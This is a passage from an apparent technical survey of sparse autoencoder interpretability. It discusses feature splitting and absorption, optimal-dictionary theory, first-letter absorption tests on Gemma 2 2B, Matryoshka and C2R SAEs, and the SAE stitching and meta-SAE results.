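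So splitting alone does not show that the network contains finer units. It is also weak evidence that relations persist. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the replacement of a broad latent by narrower ones that rarely fire together and jointly cover roughly the same inputs. If researchers identify splits by this definition, the narrower latents will cover roughly the broad one's inputs because they were selected for doing so.

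### Why an optimal dictionary has no hierarchies

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any dictionary must satisfy if no small change can lower its loss. The theory makes no assumption about how the data arose. It applies to plain dictionary learning, where the activations on each input can take whatever values minimise the loss and need not come from a particular encoder.

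One condition links the angle between two latents to when they fire. Let $\bar z_2$ be the average activation of latent 2, and rescale its activations as

$$\tilde z_2 = \frac{z_2-\bar z_2}{\bar z_2},$$

so that $\tilde z_2=-1$ whenever latent 2 is off. For a pair of latents, Dorrell's condition then requires

$$-\cos(d_1,d_2)\in\Big[\min_{z_1=0}\tilde z_2,\ \max_{z_1=0}\tilde z_2\Big].$$

In words, the negative of their cosine must lie within the range that latent 2 covers while latent 1 is off.

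If latent 1 is "dog" and latent 2 is "labrador", then "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. The condition then holds only if the cosine is 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain two latents with different directions if one never fires without the other.

Absorption removes the problem. Suppose the "labrador" latent fires on 5 per cent of inputs, always at the same strength, and the "dog" latent now fires only on other dogs. While "dog" is off, $\tilde z_2$ ranges from −1 to 19, which includes the negative of any possible cosine. Splitting works the same way, with a separate latent for each breed. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

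The theory predicts that when an optimal dictionary of any width has latents for both a parent and its child, the two never activate together. The altered relation between "short" and "starts with S" is therefore not peculiar to one SAE, and co-activation would misrepresent hierarchies in narrow and wide dictionaries alike.

A second condition of Dorrell's describes how the features a narrow dictionary leaves out can also distort the latents it has. If the dictionary has a "dog" latent but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" direction has to include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two features are perpendicular. Shi and colleagues describe a related effect called hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents merges correlated features to reduce its reconstruction error. So when a wider dictionary adds a "labrador" latent, the "dog" latent may change both when it fires and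 its direction.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, no pair violated it on the kind of web text used in training. Violations appeared when Dorrell ran the same SAE on French or German Wikipedia or on computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical. On French text, a latent for French loan words fired widely, including every time a certain grammatical latent did. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal, though the violations show that it isn't met automatically. They also show that co-activation between latents depends on the text as well as the dictionary, since the SAE was the same in every test.

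If the objective produces splitting and absorption, a different objective should reduce them. *C2R* (2026) traces both to sparsity penalties that are computed separately for each input and so do nothing to keep the choice of latents consistent across similar inputs. It adds a term computed over a batch of inputs, and reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. This supports the view that the standard objective contributes a good deal to both.

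### Toy models with controlled co-occurrence

Chanin and colleagues tested the explanation of absorption on synthetic data, where they could choose which features occurred together. They generated 50-dimensional vectors from four features with perpendicular directions. Feature 0 occurred in 25 per cent of the inputs and each of the others in 5 per cent. They trained an SAE with exactly four latents on these vectors.

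When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, with one latent for each. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, but no less often than before, and changed nothing else. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing when feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 still fired at the right times, but its decoder direction became a combination of features 0 and 1. The SAE still recovered features 2 and 3 perfectly.

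This experiment rules out interference between features as an explanation of absorption, because the four directions didn't overlap. It also rules out excess width, because there were as many latents as features. Width may still matter in practice because a latent for "starts with S" can stop firing on "short" through absorption only if the dictionary has a latent for "short", and narrow dictionaries have fewer latents for individual words. The toy model doesn't test this, since its SAEs all have the same width.

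### Whether splitting stops

Absorption reduces the sum of activations because of the triangle inequality. If two latents with different directions reconstruct a vector $x$ exactly, their activations sum to more than the length of $x$. A single latent pointing along $x$ needs an activation equal only to that length. With enough latents, the dictionary that minimizes this sum never needs two active at once. Dorrell shows that it needs only one latent for each *ray* of data, meaning each direction from the decoder's constant offset in which datapoints lie.

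This is a problem for the conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return the network's true features, because by this calculation it would return something closer to a list of the datapoints. However, training does not always use all the latents available. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on data in the shape of a cross, only four became active, one for each arm. Dictionaries used in practice also have far fewer latents than datapoints, so the limit shows what splitting tends toward as width increases, but not how much has occurred at any given width.

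A stronger penalty can stop the process earlier. In Dorrell's analysis, another latent cannot lower the loss once every reconstruction error is no longer than the penalty weight $\lambda$. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, works out a similar trade-off for a penalty on the number of active latents. Suppose that $k$ related concepts are present together, and that each has a specific part of size $\alpha$ in addition to a shared direction. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error, while one shared latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared latent is cheaper when

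$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

(Zhang calls this collapse absorption, but here the children disappear into the parent, whereas in the usual sense the child takes over from the parent.)

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, looked for such a stopping point in a small network with 64 hidden neurons. The network had learned three parity tasks, each of which involves determining whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. These tasks are simple enough that the number of meaningful features has a known bound. They trained SAEs with between 32 and 1,024 latents and a range of penalties.

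They did not count latents directly. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of all activation, their number of effective features is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i} .$$

Four equally active latents give $F=4$. If one of them splits into equal halves, $F$ rises to about 4.76 rather than 5, because rarer and weaker latents contribute less.

With a penalty weight of at least 0.1, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, though a weight of 10 suppressed the features entirely. With a weight of 0.01, the count kept rising at every width tested, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to splitting. Growth in the number of units can thus result from weak regularisation. A plateau is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the same latents recur, because the latents can change while the count stays constant. The SAEs also used the same weights for encoder and decoder, which can prevent absorption, so the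 study provides evidence only about splitting.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models, where nobody knows how many features to expect. Sparsity may even have the opposite effect there, since Chanin and colleagues found more splitting of first-letter latents in Gemma Scope SAEs with a lower L0. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because the first measures the spread of all activity and the second measures the number of latents needed to detect a letter. But they don't provide a simple rule for choosing a penalty that prevents splitting.

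### Trained SAEs and optimal dictionaries

The theoretical results derived from the objective describe dictionaries that minimise it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested whether trained SAEs resemble those dictionaries when the data contain many overlapping features. The experiment came from a published list of open problems, which specified how to vary the penalty, the dictionary size and the fraction of features in parent-child pairs. The aim was to find the settings at which SAEs begin to merge the true features instead of recovering them.

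Each sample was a sum of features drawn from a set of 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Without hierarchies, each feature appeared in one sample in 32, so a sample contained eight features on average. The features counted as fully recovered if each had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A latent counted as a merge if it was very close to a mixture of two features but not to either one alone, as the absorbed latent along $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ would be.

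In 200 fits, covering ten of the 165 planned settings, Plascencia found no full recoveries and no merges, even when every feature belonged to a parent-child pair. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, yet the median cosine between a feature and its most similar latent was only between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. The code was not sparse either. At one setting without hierarchies, about 123 of the 256 latents were active on an average sample, while the true number of active features was eight.

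Undertraining doesn't seem to be the reason. Doubling the training at one setting changed almost nothing, and 3,300 further fits with a more usual training method, covering all 165 settings, again produced no full recoveries or merges. (A third of these had only 128 latents, so they could not have recovered 256 features.)

Width made a larger difference than hierarchy. At the one setting where Plascencia's main experiment compared two sizes, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of recovered features from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent. Splits also appeared in 5 of 20 runs. Plascencia counts a feature as split if two or more latents lie within the 0.95 threshold of it. Since the data contain nothing finer than the 256 features, these splits must be duplicates.

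Theory shows that the best dictionary for two nested features has one latent for the parent and one for the combination. Plascencia's SAEs learned no such pairs, but that doesn't prove that training missed the optimum. These SAEs had to represent many more features, were trained on a finite sample, and used an encoder that computes the activations in one step. Plascencia leaves open which of these differences matters. Another reason for caution is that a far larger fraction of their latents was active than is usual in SAEs for language models.

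Other synthetic tests suggest that the outcome depends on the SAE's design. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct width and target L0. Three common designs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data settings. Recovery is therefore possible even when features overlap extremely, but good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the features.

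Part of the gap comes from the encoder. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) kept a dictionary fixed and recovered the true feature values more accurately by searching for the best activations on each synthetic sample separately. The data and the SAE's L0 also matter. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that SAEs generally failed to recover all the features unless the features were extremely sparse. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an SAE with the wrong L0 fails to separate the underlying features. Shi and colleagues summarise the later version of that work as finding mixtures of correlated features when L0 is too low and degenerate mixtures when it is too high.

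The optimum of the objective does not always predict what trained SAEs learn. It did so with four perpendicular features, and the GPT-2 SAE passed Dorrell's test on familiar text, but the expected merges never appeared with 256 overlapping features. Researchers therefore have to measure absorption in language models directly, using concepts whose presence they can check independently of the SAE.

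## Tests with labelled concepts: what happens to an absorbed parent

Chanin and colleagues used first letters to look for absorption in language models, because researchers can only show that a latent failed to fire if they know where it should fire. Anyone can check that "short" starts with S, while most concepts take judgement to label. Each word also has exactly one first letter, so the feature for a word is a strict child of the feature for its letter.

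### A reference direction for each letter

The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, whose first letter the model had to supply. The model does this task well. At the position of the new word, Chanin and colleagues recorded the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes the dot product of the activation vector with a direction $p$ and gives a positive result if the product is above a threshold. They trained the probes on 80 per cent of the words and tested them on the rest.

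The probe shows whether the letter can be read from the activations on a given word, and $p$ is a reference direction that does not depend on any SAE. When Chanin and colleagues compared $p$ with the encoder directions of an SAE's latents, one or two latents per letter usually stood out as similar to $p$. But no SAE had latents that classified first letters as well as the probe did.

When two latents stand out, the cause may be splitting. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent fires on words starting with lowercase "l" and another on those starting with capital "L". Chanin and colleagues detected such splits by training probes on only the $k$ most useful latents and raising $k$ from 1 to 15. If an additional latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. In a typical split the second latent added about 0.08 and each later one less than 0.01, so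 the exact threshold matters little.

### Confirming one case of absorption

The latents that pass this test are the letter's main latents. A word is a candidate for absorption if the probe classifies it correctly but none of these latents fires on it. "Short" is a candidate, since latent 6510 ("starts with S") is off and latent 1085 ("short") is on. But the model might be spelling the word in some other way, in which case latent 1085 would have absorbed nothing important.

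Chanin and colleagues checked this by ablation. They set one latent's activation to zero and left everything else unchanged, including the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then measured how much this reduced the difference between the model's raw score for the letter S and its average score for the other 25 letters. Removing latent 1085 reduced the difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5.

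Latent 1085 also carries whatever else the model represents about the word "short", so this result alone doesn't show that the letter component was responsible. For a second test they removed that component from the latent's decoder direction, replacing $d$ with

$$d' = d - (d\cdot p)\,p ,$$

where $p$ has length 1, and repeated the ablation. The latent no longer had a significant effect. The model's answer had depended on the part of latent 1085 that points along $p$.

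The cosine between latent 1085 and $p$ is 0.12, so only about 1.4 per cent of the latent direction's squared length lies along $p$. This small component is enough because the latent fires so strongly. In most of the cases that Chanin and colleagues detected, the cosine was between 0.05 and 0.15, far below the thresholds of 0.4 to 0.7 that researchers use to match latents. A matching test would therefore not normally reveal that the "short" latent contains anything of "starts with S".

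### How the rate varies

To count as absorption, a case also had to have a largest ablation effect at least 1.0 above the next largest, and the latent with that effect had to have a cosine with $p$ above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that start with the letter and that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues measured this rate for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and for their own SAEs, trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, whether its training used an L1 penalty or a fixed number of active latents. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the rate was higher at the larger width and at lower L0. It differed widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

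Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of six widths on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one parent latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The SAE with 1,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and the corresponding parent latent no longer fired on either name.

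The original rates are probably too low because they leave out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction, and cases of partial absorption, where the parent latent fires weakly instead of not at all. Chanin and colleagues produced partial absorption in their toy model by varying the strength of the parent feature. The child latent supplied a fixed amount of the parent's direction, about 0.78, and the parent latent made up the difference. The parent latent fired at 0.22 when the parent feature had strength 1, at 0.12 when it had strength 0.9, and not at all when it had strength 0.75.

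Most later studies use the version of the test in *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of standard measures for comparing SAEs. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, this version replaces ablation with a direct calculation of how much each latent contributes along the probe direction. For latent $j$, the share is

$$\frac{z_j\,(d_j\cdot p)}{a\cdot p} .$$

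SAEBench also has a separate score for partial absorption, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes. The calculation is fast and works in every layer, whereas ablation fails after layer 17 in Gemma 2 2B because the model has already copied the letter to the position where it will answer. But without ablation, the calculation doesn't check that the model uses the absorbed component, and rates measured with and without ablation are not directly comparable.

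Even under one version of the metric, absorption rates can differ widely between models. *C2R* reports a rate of 0.15 for a standard SAE on Llama-3-8B and less than 0.01 for one of the same design on Qwen3-8B. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large enough that it would be unwise to quote a typical absorption rate for language models.

### What remains of the parent

Absorption can therefore damage a parent latent's activation pattern while leaving its direction in the dictionary, both as the parent's own decoder direction and as a small component of its children's decoder directions.

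This is some evidence of continuity, but weaker than it seems. The probe reads the letter from the network's activations, which are the same whichever SAE is trained on them, so its success is not evidence about the dictionary. And if an SAE reconstructs those activations accurately, its active latents must together supply the letter component. Some trace of the parent's direction would therefore survive in any accurate dictionary, which an instrumentalist can accept. But accurate reconstruction does not require a single latent to supply most of the component, and the original test counts only cases in which one latent dominates.

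There is also evidence that the parent latent becomes less useful as a unit. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model named by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for a randomly chosen one. The edits worked better with SAEs of 16,000 latents than with SAEs of 65,000. Even in the layers where the method worked best, the edits completely changed the model's answer for some words and had no effect for others. One would expect this if the letter's own latent represents the letter for some words and other latents represent it for the rest.

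### Dictionaries that keep the parent

Bussmann and colleagues designed a kind of SAE that gives the parent latent a reason to keep firing. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a set of nested dictionaries trained together. In their main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the full dictionary had 65,536 latents, and the smaller ones consisted of its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Apart from a term that revives unused latents, the loss is

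$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \lVert a-\hat a^{(m)}\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of five sizes and $\hat a^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone.

Suppose that the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is not. If the general latent stops firing on "short", the smallest dictionary has nothing to replace it with, and its error rises. Absorption still makes the full dictionary sparser, but it now has a cost. (By the same reasoning, a parent and child that both fall within the first 2,048 get no protection.)

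At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, a standard design that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations instead of 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

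*C2R* aims for a similar benefit with its batch penalty, which pairs each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar and adds up the L2 norms of their activations over the batch. Suppose that a parent feature is present on 100 inputs and its child on 20 of those, always at strength 1. Without absorption, the two norms are $\sqrt{100}$ and $\sqrt{20}$, which sum to 14.5. With full absorption, the parent's latent fires on only 80 inputs and the child's fires at $\sqrt{2}$ on the other 20, so the norms are $\sqrt{80}$ and $\sqrt{40}$, which sum to 15.3. The ordinary L1 penalty is instead lower with absorption (108) than without it (120). *C2R* also multiplies its penalty by the squared cosine between the two directions, so perpendicular latents incur none.

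The paper compares this method with three others at an L0 of 100, again on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents. One of them, OrtSAE, penalises similar decoder directions, much as Till had proposed. The table gives averages over five training runs with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The last column shows how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions when it replaces the original activations, with 1 as a perfect score.

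| Method | Absorption rate | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.9597 |

The Matryoshka SAE still has the lowest rate, and the gap between it and BatchTopK is far larger than the variation between runs. The intervals for C2R and OrtSAE overlap, so their order is less certain. BatchTopK's rate is much lower here than the 0.49 that Bussmann and colleagues found. The higher L0 is a likely reason, since a single run on their text collection gave almost the same rate as here, 0.192.

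*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary by assigning latents to parents during training and letting a child fire only if its parent does. On GPT-2 small, absorption was about as low as with Matryoshka SAEs and reconstruction was better, but many latents never fired. Because the training rule forces this relation between parent and child, finding it in a Tree SAE is no evidence that the network contains it. In one example from the paper, the parent is a latent for times of day and weekdays, and it fires weakly whenever its child, a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", fires, though the two have no meaning in common.

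Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the measures in SAEBench and recommended that researchers stop using two of them, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Both test whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. In some settings their scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, and on synthetic data spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Bussmann and colleagues had cited both measures as evidence that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better, so that part of their case is now weak. Chanin excluded the absorption measure because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than general quality, so the audit neither supports nor undermines the absorption rates.

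### Whether the damaged unit was real

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption and splitting are artefacts of a short-sighted training objective, not fundamental limits of SAEs. This helps the realist about units. Two dictionaries can have the same width and L0 and be trained on the same layer of the same network, yet one has an almost intact latent for a letter and the other has a latent with many exceptions. The exceptions therefore can't be a fact about the network, and they don't count against the letter feature.

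The same reasoning also applies to the latents that survive. The Matryoshka loss rewards general latents, and each smaller dictionary is part of the larger ones. General latents therefore persist in Matryoshka SAEs partly for the same reason that the first 512 principal components persist in every longer list of components. A realist who dismisses the disappearance of some latents as a product of the training objective has to be equally suspicious of the survival of others, unless something outside the SAE favours one objective over the other.

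For first letters there is such evidence, because ablations show that the model uses the S component when it spells "short", even though the S latent is off. A dictionary whose S latent fires on every word starting with S is therefore more faithful to the network on this point than one whose S latent has exceptions. But the dictionary with exceptions would score higher on reconstruction accuracy, by 72 per cent to 70. This is a small instance of Laudan's problem, because the dictionary that reconstructs better has the less faithful S latent.

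*SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports the same mismatch in synthetic data. It compares five designs on data with known features, and Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite reconstructing the data poorly. But about two-thirds of the features in the benchmark belong to hierarchies, so the data suit a design meant to preserve them. The realist can defend "starts with S" as a unit, but that defence does not automatically extend to the thousands of other latents in the same dictionary. For most latents in a language model, researchers have neither a label nor a known feature to help them choose between objectives.

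### Beyond first letters

First letters may be an unusually favourable case for finding absorption. Most concepts don't divide words into strict, exhaustive classes, and little of what a language model does depends on spelling. Researchers have begun to test other concepts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the absorption test to families of related concepts, and Zhang uses families of nouns, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning.

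Zhang's results suggest that outside spelling there may be no single parent latent to lose. Adding a family's parent direction to the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, made the model favour the word for the general category, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. But adding a child's direction produced the same median shift. The general concept seems to belong to a subspace that the family shares, and the experiment gives no reason to pick out one direction in it as the parent. (Since Zhang uses "absorption" in a different sense, this is not a replication on new concepts.)

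All these tests depend on labels that people choose, so they cannot examine a concept that nobody has thought to label. A probe can also find a direction that separates the labelled examples even if the network does not use it. Ablation guards against this problem in the early layers.

The label may also fit the latent badly. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examined latents that absorb first letters and found that none represented a concept contained in the parent's concept. If "contained" means firing only where the parent fires, this is partly true by definition, because an absorbing latent fires where the parent doesn't. The paper's example of one latent for "s" near the start of a word and another for "st" anywhere in the word is more informative. The concepts overlap on words such as "stasis", where only the more specific "st" latent fires.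 Neither concept contains the other, so the two latents are parent and child only under the human label "starts with S".

Not every exception is a case of absorption. The same paper looked at Indonesian verbs with the prefixes *ber-* and *meN-* that the probe classified correctly and the parent latent missed. Only 1 of the 84 *ber-* verbs and 6 of the 243 *meN-* verbs met the test for absorption, which the paper attributes to the model encoding the first letter of these verbs only weakly. When a parent latent is off, another latent may have taken over its direction, or the activations may have contained little of that direction in the first place.

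## Stitching and decomposing dictionaries: are wider latents new or finer?

Labels such as first letters cover only a small part of any dictionary, so researchers have compared whole dictionaries to find out what a wider SAE's other latents add. The extra latents could respond to things the narrower SAE missed, or they could divide up what it already covered. Anthropic's researchers had seen examples of both before anyone had a systematic way to tell them apart.

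### Early observations

The best-known example of finer division is the base64 latent that split into three in a wider dictionary. Together the three cover roughly the same text as the original, and at least one of the new distinctions affects the network's predictions. Two of the three, one for digits and one for letters, promote largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent gives much lower scores to further digits. Anthropic attributes this to the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Two neighbouring digits would have formed a single token, so one digit token rarely follows another.

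When the researchers linked latents for mathematics and physics across dictionaries by how similarly they fired, they found that latents at one width could both split and merge to form the latents at the next, so these divisions do not always form a tree.

Leask and colleagues contrast this with an observation from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained SAEs on it with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and the wider ones had latents for particular chemical elements that the narrower ones lacked. Whether a concept had a latent depended heavily on how often the training text mentioned it, and wider dictionaries covered rarer concepts. Even the widest had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all.

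A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State would together pick out New York City. So a New York City latent in a wider SAE may add information, or it may only represent with one latent what the narrower SAE represented with two.

### How stitching works

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to separate these cases. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the width each time from 768 latents to 98,304. Over this range the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. They then built hybrids. With $N$ for the latents taken from a narrow SAE and $W$ for those taken from a wide one, a hybrid's reconstruction is

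$$\hat a = \alpha\, b^{N} + (1-\alpha)\, b^{W} + \sum_{i\in N} z_i d_i + \sum_{j\in W} z_j d_j ,$$

where $b^N$ and $b^W$ are the two decoders' constant offsets and $\alpha$ is the share of latents that come from the narrow SAE. (The offsets are nearly identical, so how one averages them hardly matters.) Each latent keeps its own encoder, and therefore fires exactly as it did in its original SAE.

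The basic test inserts one wide latent into the complete narrow SAE and measures the change in error. Let $r$ be the part of the activation vector that the narrow SAE fails to reconstruct. If the new latent fires at strength $z$ along a direction $d$ of length 1, the squared error changes by

$$\lVert r - z d\rVert^2 - \lVert r\rVert^2 = z^2 - 2z\,(r\cdot d).$$

If the narrow SAE already supplied everything the latent adds, $r\cdot d$ is 0 and the error rises by $z^2$, because the hybrid adds the same contribution twice. The error falls only if $r\cdot d$ exceeds $z/2$, so the narrow SAE must have been missing more than half of the latent's contribution. A fall in error is therefore good evidence that the narrow SAE lacked some of this contribution, but it may still have supplied the rest.

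Leask and colleagues call a wide SAE's latents novel if they add information missing from the narrow SAE, and reconstruction latents if they overlap with latents the narrow SAE already has. Since they could not try every combination of latents, they sorted them by cosine similarity to the narrow SAE's latents, with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2. A latent for "with" in the 1,536-latent SAE has a cosine of 0.99 with one in the 768-latent SAE, so it is a reconstruction latent. A latent for "make sure" is novel, because its closest counterpart in the narrow SAE, for words like "suggest" and "note", has a cosine of only 0.35. On text where the "make sure" latent fires, reconstruction error rises by 0.59 in the narrow SAE and 0.29 in the wide one.

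### How much is new

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask on the same SAEs, gives a full count for one pair. They inserted each of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents into the 768-latent SAE, one at a time.

| Highest cosine with a narrow latent | Error falls | Error rises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (novel) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 | 879 |
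| Total | 909 | 627 | 1,536 |

The cosine test classes 43 per cent of the wide SAE's latents as novel, and the test based on the change in error classes 59 per cent as novel. (The post's summary gives about 35 per cent, which matches neither figure for this pair.) The tests give different results for 310 latents, a fifth of the dictionary, and nearly all of these closely resemble a narrow latent but still reduce the error. One likely reason is that the narrow latent fails to fire on many of the relevant inputs. The L1 penalty also keeps activations too small, so part of a feature is missing from the reconstruction even where the right latent fires. A wide latent that makes up for either problem does not represent a new concept, so 59 per cent is probably an overestimate. Bussmann and Leask describe the cosine threshold of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary.

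The novelty doesn't seem to come from random variation in training. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 3,072 latents each, trained from different random seeds, 94 per cent of the latents were reconstruction latents and only 6 per cent looked novel. L0 is a possible confounder in the smallest pair, where it rises from 35.2 to 39.5, but from 3,072 latents upward it stays between 42 and 44.

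The result also doesn't depend much on comparing directions instead of activations, at least for similar latents. Among pairs of latents in these two SAEs with a cosine above 0.5, decoder similarity accounts for 87 per cent of the variation in activation similarity. Bussmann and Leask obtained similar results with two SAEs on Pythia-410M, and Leask and colleagues with two on Gemma 2 2B.

All these figures are shares of the *wide* dictionary, so they don't show how many narrow latents survive in every wider dictionary. Peng and colleagues measured that over a larger range of widths.

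### Moving from one dictionary to the next

Inserting all 657 novel latents at once reduced the narrow SAE's error by almost 10 per cent. The wide SAE's error is 18 per cent lower than the narrow SAE's, so the novel latents close about half the gap. To go further, Leask and colleagues also had to replace the narrow latents with the wide ones in each group connected by high cosine similarity. Insertions raise L0, but swaps usually lower it because the wide latents represent the same information more sparsely. By alternating insertions and swaps, they moved from 768 latents to 12,288 in four stages.

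Published accounts differ on how swaps affect the error. According to Bussmann and Leask, most swaps raise it when made individually. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (Leask et al., 2024), an early workshop version, describes an interpolation in which the error falls at every step, while the later paper reports that it falls on average. Since the sequence ends at the wider SAE, the swaps together must lower the error. A single swap can still raise it, because the incoming latents were trained to work alongside others that haven't been added yet.

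This is some evidence that families of latents correspond across widths even where single latents don't. But if most swaps do some damage when made alone, the correspondence is only approximate.

Novel latents from several widths can also be combined in one dictionary. Bussmann and Leask started with the 768-latent SAE, added the novel latents from each wider SAE in turn, and retrained the decoder. The result, which they named Frankenstein's SAE, had a lower error with 40,214 latents than the ordinary SAE had with 98,304. But it was less sparse, as a version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288.

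### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some reconstruction latents resemble several narrow latents at once, as a "blue square" latent resembles both "blue" and "square". This suggested to Leask and colleagues that wide SAEs don't only divide broad latents but also combine them. To look for combinations, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It approximates each direction as

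$$d_j \approx c + \sum_k y_{jk}\, m_k ,$$

where $c$ is a constant offset, the $m_k$ are the directions of the meta-latents, and only a few of the weights $y_{jk}$ are above zero. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents for the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, with about four active on each direction.

One of the 49,152 latents fires on references to Albert Einstein. Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, list its six meta-latents along with the latents most similar to it in an ordinary SAE of 3,072. Four of the six have an obvious counterpart there:

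| Meta-latent | Weight | Counterpart in the 3,072-latent SAE | Cosine with "Einstein" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | Astronomical terms | 0.30 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany or Germans | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | – | – |
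| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | – | – |

The decomposition makes sense but is incomplete. If the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1, they account for only about 37 per cent of the squared length of the "Einstein" direction, which is the sum of the squared weights. Across all 49,152 latents, the meta-SAE explains 55 per cent of the variance. Bart and colleagues accept that the meta-latents do not fully capture the "Einstein" latent. The remainder could be something specific to Einstein or further components that the meta-SAE missed.

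Leask and colleagues also tested whether the decompositions make sense in general. They gave GPT-4o-mini written explanations of the meta-latents active on a latent and asked which of five latents the explanations fitted best. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. Because the wrong options were random latents, the test shows that the components are usually on topic, but not that they are complete or basic.

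"Einstein" also shows a weakness in sorting latents by cosine. Its highest cosine with any latent in the 3,072-latent SAE is 0.39, below the 0.7 threshold, so it counts as novel. Yet according to the meta-SAE, it is largely a combination of things the narrow SAE already represents. An equal mixture of six perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.41 with each of them, so low similarity to every individual latent is weak evidence of new content. The insertion test is better here, because inserting a combination of existing latents would raise the error. In the one pair with a full count, 628 of the 657 low-cosine latents lowered the error, so most of them added something.

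### Are the components more basic?

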